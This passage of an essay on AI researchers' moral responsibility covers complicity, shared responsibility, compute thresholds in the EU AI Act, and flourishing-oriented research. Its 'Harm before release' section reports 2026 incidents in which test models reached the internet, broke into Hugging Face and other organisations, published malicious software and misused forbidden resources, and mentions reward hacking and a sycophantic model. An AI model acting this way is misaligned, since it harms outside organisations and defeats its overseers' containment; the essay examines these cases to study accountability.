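In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that a person who intentionally participates in what a group does is accountable for the harm or wrong the group does, whatever difference she makes. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had not. Kutz thinks each was still accountable for the destruction, because each intended to do his part in the raid.

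This fits the engineer's relation to her laboratory fairly well. She cleans data as her part in building and releasing the model, and she will probably say "we released it" with some pride. If the laboratory knowingly releases a dangerously untested model, and she knows this and carries on, she is taking part in a reckless release. If the manager hid the cancellation from her, she believed she was taking part in a careful release, and it would be harsh to blame her for the deception.

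Kutz's principle does not make her a participant in the fraud, because the fraud is not part of her laboratory's project. The principle also applies less well to people further up the supply chain. A volunteer who maintains a free toolkit does not share a project with every company that downloads it, and a worker who labels images may not know what the images are for. Some of these people may still be able to make the chain safer, but complicity is a poor explanation of why they should.

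### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young studied harms that arise when many people follow accepted rules. Her main example was the clothing industry, where shoppers look for cheap clothes, shops look for cheap suppliers, and the result is sweatshops that few of these people want. Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), published after her death, that everyone who contributes to such a process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, even if they are not guilty of anything. Because nobody can change the process alone, they mostly have to meet this responsibility by acting with others.

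Young proposed four factors for deciding what each person should do. Power is the ability to influence the process. Privilege is what a person gains from the process, which often means she can change her habits without much hardship. Interest is her stake in changing the process, and Young thought that the victims, who have the greatest interest, share the responsibility too. Collective ability is access to a group, such as a union or a church, that can already act together. The table applies these factors to the chain that leads from AI research to misuse.

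| | Doctoral student | Laboratory engineer | Research director |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power** | Chooses some of her topics and has a say in what she uploads | Can fix her own component and report weaknesses | Can fund tests, delay a release and choose its form |
| **Privilege** | Modest pay, but a field with plenty of funding and good prospects | High pay and skills that other employers want | Very high pay, reputation and often a stake in the company |
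| **Interest in change** | Will work for decades in a field whose reputation may suffer | Does not want strangers to misuse her work, but may own shares | Needs public trust, but also needs the product to ship |
| **Collective ability** | Co-authors, fellow students and conference reviewers | Colleagues who can raise a concern together | Other directors, conference organisers and officials |

The student can find out how others have used similar methods and tell readers what she finds, but we should not expect her to redesign the industry. The engineer may have no vote on the release, but she can make sure those who vote know about the weakness. The director has by far the most power and the strongest incentive not to use it, so she has good reason to give somebody else the authority to stop her.

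Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025), in *Irresponsible AI*, make an argument close to Young's about privilege. They call AI researchers "implicated subjects", a term for people who benefit indirectly from harms, and mention the high salaries, travel grants and luxury parties that corporate money pays for. They say researchers need not feel guilty about this position, but that it should lead them to examine their own projects and act collectively. One can accept this without sharing their view that large technology companies are fundamentally at odds with responsible AI.

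Young's factors do not produce a score, and they can conflict. For example, a rich engineer whose colleagues ignore her has plenty of privilege but little power. Martha Nussbaum raised another problem, about blame, in her foreword to Young's book. If a person has a duty and does nothing for years, it seems that we can eventually blame her for it. Young wanted to avoid blame because it makes people defensive, but a duty that nobody can be blamed for neglecting is hard to distinguish from a suggestion. It makes more sense to begin without blame and allow it later, for example when a director has ignored several warnings.

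### Putting someone in charge beforehand

If everybody shares responsibility for preventing misuse, each person may wait for the others. Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) raises the same worry, but replies that inquiries and tribunals have often managed to distribute responsibility for accidents with many causes. This is true, but inquiries come after the accident, and some avoid saying who was responsible. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for choosing not to blame individuals. One of its chairmen later explained that if the report had contained a paragraph blaming Condoleezza Rice, the New York Times would have written about nothing else.

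Thompson proposes assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. An organisation should appoint people to look for faults in how it works and to fix them or recommend changes. If a disaster happens because they did not do this, everyone knows whom to blame, even though many others contributed. He admits that this increases the number of people involved. The overseers also have to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best usually have friends in it.

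People can share responsibility without all having the same task. In the invented case, the laboratory could have made one named person responsible for confirming, before any release, that the test had taken place. The other 999 would still have had duties, but simpler ones, such as telling her what they knew.

If only individuals are blamed, a company can dismiss an engineer, announce that it has dealt with the problem, and carry on as before. Thompson objects just as strongly to blaming only the organisation, because then either every member shares the blame equally or every member escapes it. Dismissing the manager who cancelled the test does not compensate the victims. A company can pay compensation that no engineer could afford, and we can make it pay without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. What the law should require of companies is a separate question, but fining the company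 does not excuse the manager.

Companies can also give responsibility to people who lack the power to act on it. Widder and Nafus found that teams often passed ethics paperwork to contractors because it was tedious work that nobody else wanted. A contractor who fills in the form usually can't delay the release. If the model does harm, her name will be on the document, while the people who could have delayed the release can say that someone else was responsible for ethics.

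## What changes when systems are large and costly to train

Most of the arguments so far apply equally to a model that a student trains on a laptop. Critics of AI research still tend to single out systems that need a lot of computing power, and it is not obvious why. How much a system needs does not matter morally in itself. A weather model that needs a supercomputer may harm nobody, and a secret police force could use a face recognition program that runs on a phone.

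If the expense of training matters, it must be because of other things that tend to accompany it. An expensive model is often used in many products, so its faults recur across them. Few organisations can build one, which gives each of them more influence. People have to plan and pay for the training, so they have a chance to decline. If the makers publish the weights, they cannot take them back.

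### What a training run costs

Researchers measure training in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Training therefore took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

To estimate the cost of computation, suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take that chip almost 800 years, or 10,000 such chips about a month, and the rent would be about $14 million. Salaries, data and failed experiments would cost extra. At the same prices, GPT-3 would cost less than half a million dollars to train, compared with the estimate of around $5 million when it was new.

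A model that only a few companies can afford today may therefore be affordable for many in a few years. But the largest models have grown much faster than prices have fallen. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) found that the number of parameters in large models was doubling every five months, while the price of a gigabyte of memory had hardly changed in a decade. In 2013, a researcher could train a leading model in a day on a gaming console, but by 2020 the largest training runs needed more than the biggest supercomputers could offer.

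### Faults that repeat

A foundation model is trained on broad data and then adapted by other people to many tasks. Suppose ten employers use models to sort job applications, and each model wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants. If the models make unrelated mistakes, a suitable person who applies to all ten has about one chance in ten trillion of being rejected everywhere. If the employers have all adapted the same foundation model and their versions make the same mistakes, 5% of suitable applicants will be rejected everywhere. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes now all fall on the same people. Computer scientists call this situation "algorithmic monoculture".

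Real cases fall in between, because each employer adapts the model differently. Sharing a model also has advantages. Its makers can test it more thoroughly than ten employers could test ten models, and when they repair a fault, everyone can benefit. If better testing cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, far fewer people would lose out overall, but those few would still have nowhere else to apply. The makers therefore have reason to take more care with a shared model and to give the companies that adapt it an easy way to report faults, but not necessarily to stop sharing it.

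This reason depends on how many people rely on a model, not on how much computing power went into it. Brotli, a data compression tool, didn't need a supercomputer to create, but it is part of a great deal of web software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error months earlier without realising it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Cost matters because a company that has spent millions on a model needs many customers to recover the money, so expensive models usually end up in many products.

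### Few builders

If few organisations can build a system, each is harder to replace, which weakens the excuse that someone else would build it. Each also has more influence over the rest of the field. Varoquaux and colleagues describe how this happens in research. Reviewers ask for large-scale experiments, most university laboratories can't afford them, and so academics depend on companies for computing power. The companies then affect which questions academics can study, as well as which products people can buy.

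The high cost of training a system strengthens the case for holding the laboratory and its leaders responsible for how it is used much more than the case for holding most of their employees responsible. Larger projects usually need more staff, so an engineer on one may have less say over the model than a student has over a model she trains on her laptop.

Cooperation is also easier when only a few laboratories can train such systems. The heads of five laboratories could meet to discuss postponing a dangerous kind of model, if competition law allowed it, whereas ten thousand hobbyists could hardly agree to do so. A laboratory that says it would slow down if its rivals did should therefore be able to explain what it has done to get them to agree.

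### Deciding not to build

A $14 million training run has to be planned, unlike a dangerous theorem, which a mathematician may find while looking for something else. Somebody has to write a budget, reserve the chips and set a date. That planning is an obvious occasion to ask whether to go ahead, and at least one person has the authority to say no.

The laboratory has choices besides building the model or doing nothing. It could train a smaller model, leave out some of the data, or wait until it has finished a safety test. It could also ask the people the system would affect whether they want it. Patients in a clinic, for example, might prefer a receptionist to a more efficient machine, and that would be a good reason not to build the machine even if it worked perfectly.

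The decision is partly an individual one because, if Bernard Williams was right about integrity, it matters to a researcher whether she builds a bad model or someone else does. It is also a decision for the profession, because when one company builds the most effective version of a dubious product, competitors who stay out may lose customers. A researcher can decline to work on the product, but she can't remove that pressure from everybody else. A profession might be able to, if its members agreed on what they would not build and set up a way to review projects. Medicine has oaths, ethics committees and drug regulators, whereas AI researchers have codes of ethics but fewer procedures that can stop a project.

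The professional part of this argument is more convincing because it applies even to researchers who have no personal objection to the work. But if each researcher waits for the profession to decide, it could become a new version of the disclaimer. Researchers are members of the profession, and its rules will not change unless some of them ask for that.

Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, so the decision to start training is partly a guess. But a laboratory can change course during a long training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model was learning to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly. It went back to an earlier copy, changed the tasks and resumed training. A laboratory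 that can do this can't claim that it had to make all its decisions at the beginning, when it knew least.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights matters more when the model was expensive to train, although nobody can recall the weights of a small model either. While a laboratory keeps an expensive model to itself, a fraudster would need $14 million to train one like it. If the laboratory publishes the weights, he needs only enough money to run the model. Publication makes the most difference to people who, unlike a wealthy government, could not have trained their own. They include fraudsters, but also researchers who want to adapt the model to a neglected language and outsiders who want to check it for faults.

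A laboratory should therefore want better evidence before publishing weights than before offering a model it can withdraw. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous ability, which three months of testing would reveal. Publishing a model with that ability would cause 5,000 units of harm, while waiting would deprive honest users of 100 units of benefit. The expected harm from publishing immediately is 10% of 5,000, or 500, which is more than 100, so the laboratory should wait. If the chance were below 2%, the expected harm would be less than 100, and it should publish immediately.

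If the laboratory could take the weights back, it could publish at once, withdraw the model when the tests revealed a problem, and be responsible only for the harm done in the meantime. Staged release, which OpenAI tried with GPT-2, is one way to gain time for testing. None of this shows that laboratories should never publish weights. In the example, if the tests find nothing, users get the model three months late.

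### Whether the scale is necessary

People often defend a risky model by pointing to its benefits, but they should also ask whether a smaller model could provide them. Varoquaux and colleagues argue that it often could. They mention a study on predicting epilepsy that found no difference between deep learning and statistical methods that need much less computation. A robot that could serve dishes and do other household tasks relied on a 2016 vision model with 11 million parameters and a size of only 22 megabytes. They accept that scale is sometimes useful, but think the field overemphasizes it and neglects problems in health, education and climate.

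We can't learn much about open-ended work from these examples, because a small model may predict epilepsy as well as a large one and still be useless for writing a long computer program. The largest developers' models have also become much more capable since 2024, capable enough that some of them broke into other companies' computers in 2026. The criticism is strongest when a laboratory justifies its largest general-purpose model by citing a medical use that a small model could serve, because the benefit to patients is then a reason to build the small model.

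Large training runs also use a lot of electricity. Varoquaux and colleagues doubt that greater efficiency will solve this, because people tend to use a technology more when it becomes cheaper to use. However large the problem is, the electricity for training is used before the model has any customers, so its makers can't say that users are responsible for the resulting pollution and can only argue that the model is worth it.

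### Compute as a legal trigger

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider, usually a company, must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same category. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

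The table applies the European threshold to three invented models, using the rule of thumb and the prices above.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Cost of chips | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | 7 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ | $0.9 million | No |
| **Large model** | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | $12.5 million | No |
| **Same model, more data** | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $16.7 million | Yes |

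The two large models would probably behave in much the same way, yet the law presumes a systemic risk only from one of them. Any numerical limit separates similar cases like this, and speed limits are useful anyway. A company can also estimate compute before training begins, so it doesn't have to build a dangerous model to discover the danger. Students and small companies fall below the threshold.

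The more serious objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger, because small models also do harm. An image generator that fits on a home computer can produce intimate pictures of people without their consent, and face recognition takes far fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. Varoquaux and colleagues criticise both the Act and the American order for assuming that larger models are more powerful and more dangerous. They point out that performance varies as much among models of similar size as it does between models of different sizes. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it some of the same abilities with much less training of its own.

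One alternative is to base the rules on what a model can do, as OpenAI does in its own safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company requires monitoring during certain kinds of training and testing for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It added stricter monitoring for its Astra models when it decided in August 2026 that they might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. Capability is closer to what we care about, but a company can measure it only once there is a model to test, and it may have an interest in the result. The best rules would probably use compute to decide who has to test, and the test results to decide what they have to do next.

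The European duties apply to the provider, not to the individual researchers who trained the model, but a company can only test a model through its employees. An engineer who knows her employer's test was a sham may not have broken any rule that applies to her, but she has still helped her employer evade its duty.

### Harm before release

In 2026, several models did harm while their makers were still testing them. The disclaimer doesn't fit these cases, because it depends on researchers finishing a system and handing it over before anyone does harm with it.

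In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they reached it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, played a smaller part, but OpenAI was running it in a test and no customer was involved.

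OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in its technical report that it missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, one team saw an agent (a model that can take actions such as running code) reach the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. It developed that system partly with hindsight, but it already had similar monitoring in July and was not using it on these tests.

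OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so their report does not provide an independent account of what OpenAI did about the warning in May.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In one case they reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and in another a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing. Anthropic and the outside company that built the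 tests had believed the models had no internet access, but someone had left it open by mistake.

These cases were rare, involving six of the 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. But the search had missed some records, and in September *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

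Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had treated the real internet as part of a simulation. It later concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence in their reasoning that the systems were real, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic is most worried about Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software. When researchers reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Although a misconfigured network gave the model the opportunity to cause harm, its training had evidently not taught it to stop.

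OpenAI has since searched more widely. By early October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that these include four Australian government bodies. Not every case was a break-in, and OpenAI considers the attack on Hugging Face the most severe it has found.

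The argument that responsibility passes to the user does not work here, because its first premise is that the harm comes from another person's free and informed act. No outside user asked these models to attack anyone. The companies built the models, chose the tests and ran them, so they were also the users.

These were laboratory accidents, like a chemical leak, and they don't show who is responsible when a fraudster uses a finished model a year later. A researcher could consistently accept responsibility for everything up to release and nothing after it. But this is a much narrower claim than the disclaimer that her job is only to make the system work. She can't find out whether a model of this kind works without running it, and running it can harm people outside the laboratory even before release.

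The tests were also precautions. Developers run them to learn what a model can do before releasing it, and they often switch off its safeguards to get an accurate result. Developers should keep testing, but they need to contain a test as carefully as they would contain the danger they are testing for. The European threshold may not help much with this, because the AI Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market.

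Many people contributed to the accidents, including an outside contractor in Anthropic's case. Anthropic wrote in July that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is an example of forward-looking responsibility, since the company accepted the job of preventing another incident without first settling how much of the blame belonged to the contractor. The affected organisations may reasonably still want that question answered.

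Both companies also paused some of their work. OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 26 August. It also locked away the weights of the model that had done most of the damage, which would have achieved little if it had already published them. Its monitoring now uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training.

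In September, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company again paused the training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with internet access blocked. OpenAI had used teams of agents to look for ways out, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. METR and Redwood had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told both groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that neither had verified the repairs.

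The pauses are good evidence that a laboratory can interrupt expensive training even while it has rivals, but weaker evidence that it would give up a model altogether. Each pause was short, came after something had gone wrong, and ended when the company judged that it was ready. Anthropic distinguishes slowing down inside one company from slowing down across the industry, which it says requires coordination between companies and governments.

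There is also some evidence that developers can change how their models behave in such situations. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models routine tasks and left forbidden resources within reach. Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8% of the scenarios, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newest models in 0.6% to 1.6%. Anthropic designed the test itself and deliberately weakened the barriers, so these figures do not measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. We also cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to the pauses. But the large difference between models from the same company suggests that much of this behaviour depends on how the company trains them, which its customers do not control.

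## What aligning research with human flourishing asks of a researcher

A laboratory that trains its models not to break into other people's computers avoids one kind of harm, but it may not make anybody's life better. Researchers who align their work with human flourishing try to improve lives as well as avoid harm. This is a much bigger demand, and what it requires depends on what flourishing is.

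### Harmless but still bad for its users

VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, define flourishing as the relative attainment of a state in which every part of a person's life is good, including her surroundings. They say "relative" because nobody attains that state completely. They divide flourishing into six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The first five are worth having for their own sake, while financial security matters mainly because it helps people attain the other five.

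By this definition, a product can be bad for people without injuring or deceiving anyone. One of VanderWeele and Teubner's examples is a chatbot designed to do students' homework. Suppose it gives correct answers, keeps their data private and refuses to explain how to make a bomb. It would pass the usual safety tests, and the students would like it. But a student who has it write all her essays probably won't learn to write, which was the point of the essays. They note that a nearly identical algorithm could be useful to someone who needs help with a statistical analysis. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because the harm depends on what the user needed to do for herself.

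In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, make a similar complaint about AI safety research. They argue that most alignment work tries to stop models from doing harm, which gives developers a "floor without ceiling" because the rules prohibit bad behaviour but do not describe excellent behaviour. They compare this to psychology, which for most of the twentieth century studied mental illness and learned a lot about treating it, but could not work out from this what a good life was. They use "positive alignment" to mean developing systems that remain safe and also actively support flourishing, in ways that users and communities choose for themselves.

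One reason safety rules are not enough is that developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and people may prefer flattery to the truth. Carlini recalls a weekend when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that would agree with just about anything. OpenAI had wanted to make the model more personable, and withdrew it after realising how it was behaving.

*Positive Alignment* is mainly about models, but a researcher can apply the same thinking to her own work. She can ask not only whether her project could hurt anyone, but also whose life it would improve and whether she could do more good with the same time and computers. Carlini cites the journalist Karen Hao's report that when the Chinese company Baidu was racing to build its equivalent of ChatGPT, staff working on AI for drug discovery had to suspend their research and give up their chips. Patients may have had to wait longer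 for a drug as a result, even if the chatbot never harmed anyone.

### What influential papers value

Machine learning papers have rarely discussed such questions. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper. They noted every quality that a sentence presented as desirable, and found 59 such values. They also recorded whether each paper connected its work to a need in society and whether it mentioned possible harm.

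| What the paper did | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Valued performance, such as higher accuracy | 96% |
| Valued generalization, meaning that a method works on varied data or tasks | 89% |
| Valued efficiency | 84% |
| Valued novelty | 77% |
| Mentioned a need in society | 32% |
| Gave at least some explanation of how the work would meet that need | 15% |
| Explained this rigorously | 4% |
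| Mentioned possible harm | 2% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

These numbers describe influential papers, not typical ones, and they end just before NeurIPS began asking for broader impact statements. Some of the omissions are also reasonable. A paper on a faster way to project a vector onto a ball has little bearing on social harm, and a compulsory paragraph on the subject would probably be filler. But the sample also included papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video, and none of these mentioned surveillance or deepfakes.

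Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field defines its values in ways that give more power to those who already have it. For example, researchers usually praise an efficient method because it lets them train a bigger model, and only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources. The claim about power is harder to establish by reading papers, because a cheaper method can help a poor university even if its inventors never thought of that.

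A researcher may care about harm but leave it out of a short paper because reviewers reward performance. *Abstracted Away* (2026), in which researchers recount their own experience, gives some idea of the conversations behind the papers. The researchers had hoped to build AI for social good and were "sickened" to learn that computer vision was being used in surveillance and military work. Their fellow graduate students were curious about the social effects of research but emotionally distant from them. Discussions of computer vision still emphasised its benefits after reports of destructive uses had become widespread. A few people's recollections can't show how common this was, but they fit the pattern in the papers.

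### Search and rescue

When researchers do mention society, they may mention only the good their work could do. Search and rescue is a favourite benefit in sidepromising, the term introduced earlier for justifying harmful work by its hypothetical benefits. Scott and his co-author, the roboticist Ryan Blake Jackson, found the phrase "search and rescue" in 155 papers from one robotics conference over 20 years, and in roughly 192 papers from another. Some of the robots are for rescuing people, such as a Japanese one with a conveyor belt that draws an unconscious person into its body. But other researchers have cited search and rescue as a reason for building robots that express emotions through colour and vibration, or swarms of robots for entertainment.

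Much of the research on rescue drones is about finding people, with little attention to rescuing them, and software that finds a lost hiker can also find a man running from soldiers. Scott and Jackson describe an image dataset for training rescue drones that includes people running and people who seem to be hiding under cars. These images may have an innocent explanation, since a frightened child may hide from the people looking for her, but a researcher who includes them should at least discuss who else might be hiding from a drone.

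Scott and Jackson also say that drones have helped rescue about as many people in total, by a manufacturer's count, as drone strikes killed in Pakistan in 2010 alone. This comparison is less helpful because armed military aircraft carried out the strikes, so we can learn little from it about what a new person-detection program would add.

They use image generators to show how sidepromising can combine with the excuse that one contributor is too small to matter. The paper that introduced an early type of image generator did not mention social effects. A later paper on a newer type briefly mentioned gendered violence towards women, but said it was "not clear" how much the new method added to the problem. Early researchers can therefore say that nobody could have known, while later researchers can say that the damage was already done.

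Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, point out that claims about social benefits help researchers attract money and influence, although the methods often don't deliver what the papers claim. They want researchers to spell out and defend such claims. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines similar claims in US Senate hearings at which ten of the sixteen participants represented industry. It finds that broad promises about medicine, education and the climate made any harm seem worth it, and that speakers largely treated the benefits as universal without asking whether a small group would get most of them.

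Researchers can fairly mention benefits that don't exist yet, since nearly all research starts with a hope. Sidepromising is wrong because it applies a lower standard of evidence to benefits than to harms. Carlini makes this point about the leaders of his own industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has justified building language models partly by suggesting that they could help eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan. Someone who finds that plausible can't dismiss a serious risk just because it sounds like science fiction.

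### Five duties

A researcher who wants her work to serve human flourishing can consider its effects, disclose them, reduce the harmful ones, redirect her research, or decline the work. These steps usually get harder in that order. The table applies them to an invented project, a program that finds people in drone video.

| Duty | Before the project | During the project | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
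| **Consider** | Ask who would want the program, and what rescue teams lack | Ask again if the funder or the results change | Find out who has used it, and for what |
| **Disclose** | Tell colleagues and the funder about likely harmful uses | Record tests that reveal a worrying ability | Publish the likely harms beside the benefits, and correct promises that failed |
| **Reduce** | Choose data and goals that suit rescue better than pursuit | Leave out images of people hiding, if rescuers don't need them | Offer the program to rescue services instead of uploading it |
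| **Redirect** | Study how to carry injured people to safety instead | Move time from detection to getting help to the people found | Choose a next project that rescuers have asked for |
| **Decline** | Turn down the grant | Stop if the real purpose turns out to be pursuit | Refuse to adapt the program for a buyer who wants to hunt people |

Considering the effects of research may take only an afternoon. Disclosing them can be riskier, since a reviewer may hold an honest paragraph against the paper. Reducing harm may mean accepting lower accuracy, which is hard in a field where 96% of the most influential papers value performance. A researcher who redirects her work may lose years of expertise, and one who declines a project may lose her job. This order of difficulty can vary, however. A professor with several grants can turn one down fairly easily, whereas a student may find it easier to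 redesign her experiment than to refuse her supervisor's money.

Not every researcher has to do all five. If a researcher considers the effects carefully and finds that the likely harm is trivial, she may only need to stay alert after that. But she can't know this without considering the effects, so nearly every researcher has that duty. How much more she should do depends on how bad and how likely the harm is, and on how much her action would help.

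Taking one of the easier steps doesn't always excuse her from the harder ones. If the funder wants to use the program to hunt refugees, including a frank paragraph about refugees doesn't make it acceptable to carry on. Building a more ethical version, as the researchers in *Abstracted Away* were advised to do, isn't always enough either. Scott and Jackson give the example of face recognition that makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people. Correcting this would spare some people from false accusations but also give an oppressive police force a better tool. A researcher should discuss both effects, and may reasonably decide that some police forces should not have the tool at all.

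The duty to redirect is the one most closely connected with flourishing, because a researcher can meet the other duties and still spend her career on harmless programs that nobody needs. VanderWeele and Teubner recommend that developers spend the vast majority of their effort on products whose effects seem clearly beneficial or neutral, even if other products would make more money. Since they accept neutral products, a researcher who improves a train timetable doesn't have to show that it gives passengers' lives meaning.

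### Carlini's appeal to the people who made the problem

In October 2025, Carlini gave a keynote at a conference of language-model researchers and asked them to redirect their work. He published an extended version the following month. He had looked briefly through that year's papers and found that about 80% were about making language models better. About 20% were on something close to safety if he counted very generously, and about 10% if he did not. The proportions were similar in 2024. He said that if things had gone badly in five years, it would not be because too few people had worked on making the models better.

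This was a rough count, and its categories overlap. For example, research that gets models to invent fewer facts both improves them and protects people. Work that helps a model understand a neglected language may contribute more to human flourishing than a mediocre safety paper. So the count is better evidence that few researchers study risk than that 80% are doing something wrong.

Carlini also compared his audience with the many people who worked on improving nicotine and cigarettes in the 1950s, a legacy he did not want for himself. The comparison is harsh, since cigarettes had few benefits to weigh against the deaths they caused, whereas Carlini thinks there is a good chance that language models will be very valuable, though he doesn't claim to know whether they are worth it. But it does show that we can't judge whether research is good for people by its quality. A chemist could have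 made an elegant discovery about filters that persuaded more people to smoke.

In the same talk, Carlini told his audience, "You made the problem, it's your job to fix it." When he gave a talk to cryptographers two months earlier, one of them asked why he was trying to persuade them to work on AI safety. The cryptographer said that they had not made the problem and that he just wanted to work on his "nicely scoped math proofs". Carlini admits he does not have a great counterargument.

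The cryptographer is right if the duty comes only from having made the problem. But people also have some duty to help with problems they did not cause, as a doctor on a plane should help a passenger who collapses. Iris Marion Young's factors, from the discussion of shared responsibility, also support this duty, since a cryptographer may have the power to help. The duty is weaker, though, and applies to anyone with a useful skill. A cryptographer who makes people's messages more secure may already be doing her share.

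Carlini's reasoning also applies poorly to some of his audience. A doctoral student at her first conference on language models did not create the problem either, but she is about to start adding to it. That is a better reason for her to think about her choice of topic than anything her supervisor did before she arrived.

### Whose idea of the good life

Researchers who aim at flourishing have to rely on some idea of a good life, and people have disagreed about this for thousands of years. Laukkonen and colleagues sort theories of well-being into four families. In hedonic theories, well-being is happiness. In conative theories, it is getting what one wants, which can include what one would want after thinking about it. In objective list theories, some things, such as friendship and understanding, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. In perfectionist theories, well-being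 is the excellent use of human capacities, such as courage and practical wisdom.

These theories can give different answers about the homework chatbot. A hedonist might approve of it if the free evenings made the student happy enough, while someone who holds an objective list theory would object that she had understood nothing. Laukkonen and colleagues do not choose between the theories, because they think the goods in them tend to support one another. Virtues help people achieve goals, for instance, and achievement makes them happy. This is often true but not always, since courage can get people killed.

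The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* replies that people have flourished without agreeing on a theory, and that they agree on many of the ingredients, such as supportive relationships and meaningful work. Where they disagree, communities could adapt a system to their own values. This is a good reply for many everyday choices. For example, if the student later fails an exam that she badly wanted to pass, all four theories give a reason to fault the chatbot.

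The reply works less well for research on divisive political questions. PRIM&R's *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, a blog post from an American research-ethics organisation, recalls a discussion about the boards that approve research on people. The discussion suggested that some of the boards' staff would regard research supporting the value of gun control as harmful. No definition of flourishing will settle that dispute. The post concludes that reviewers still can't ignore what a study will do to people, and the same is true of researchers.

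People usually agree more easily about what is harmful than about what makes a life good, as Laukkonen and colleagues accept. A researcher can therefore be more confident when she reduces a serious harm than when she redirects her work towards her own idea of flourishing.

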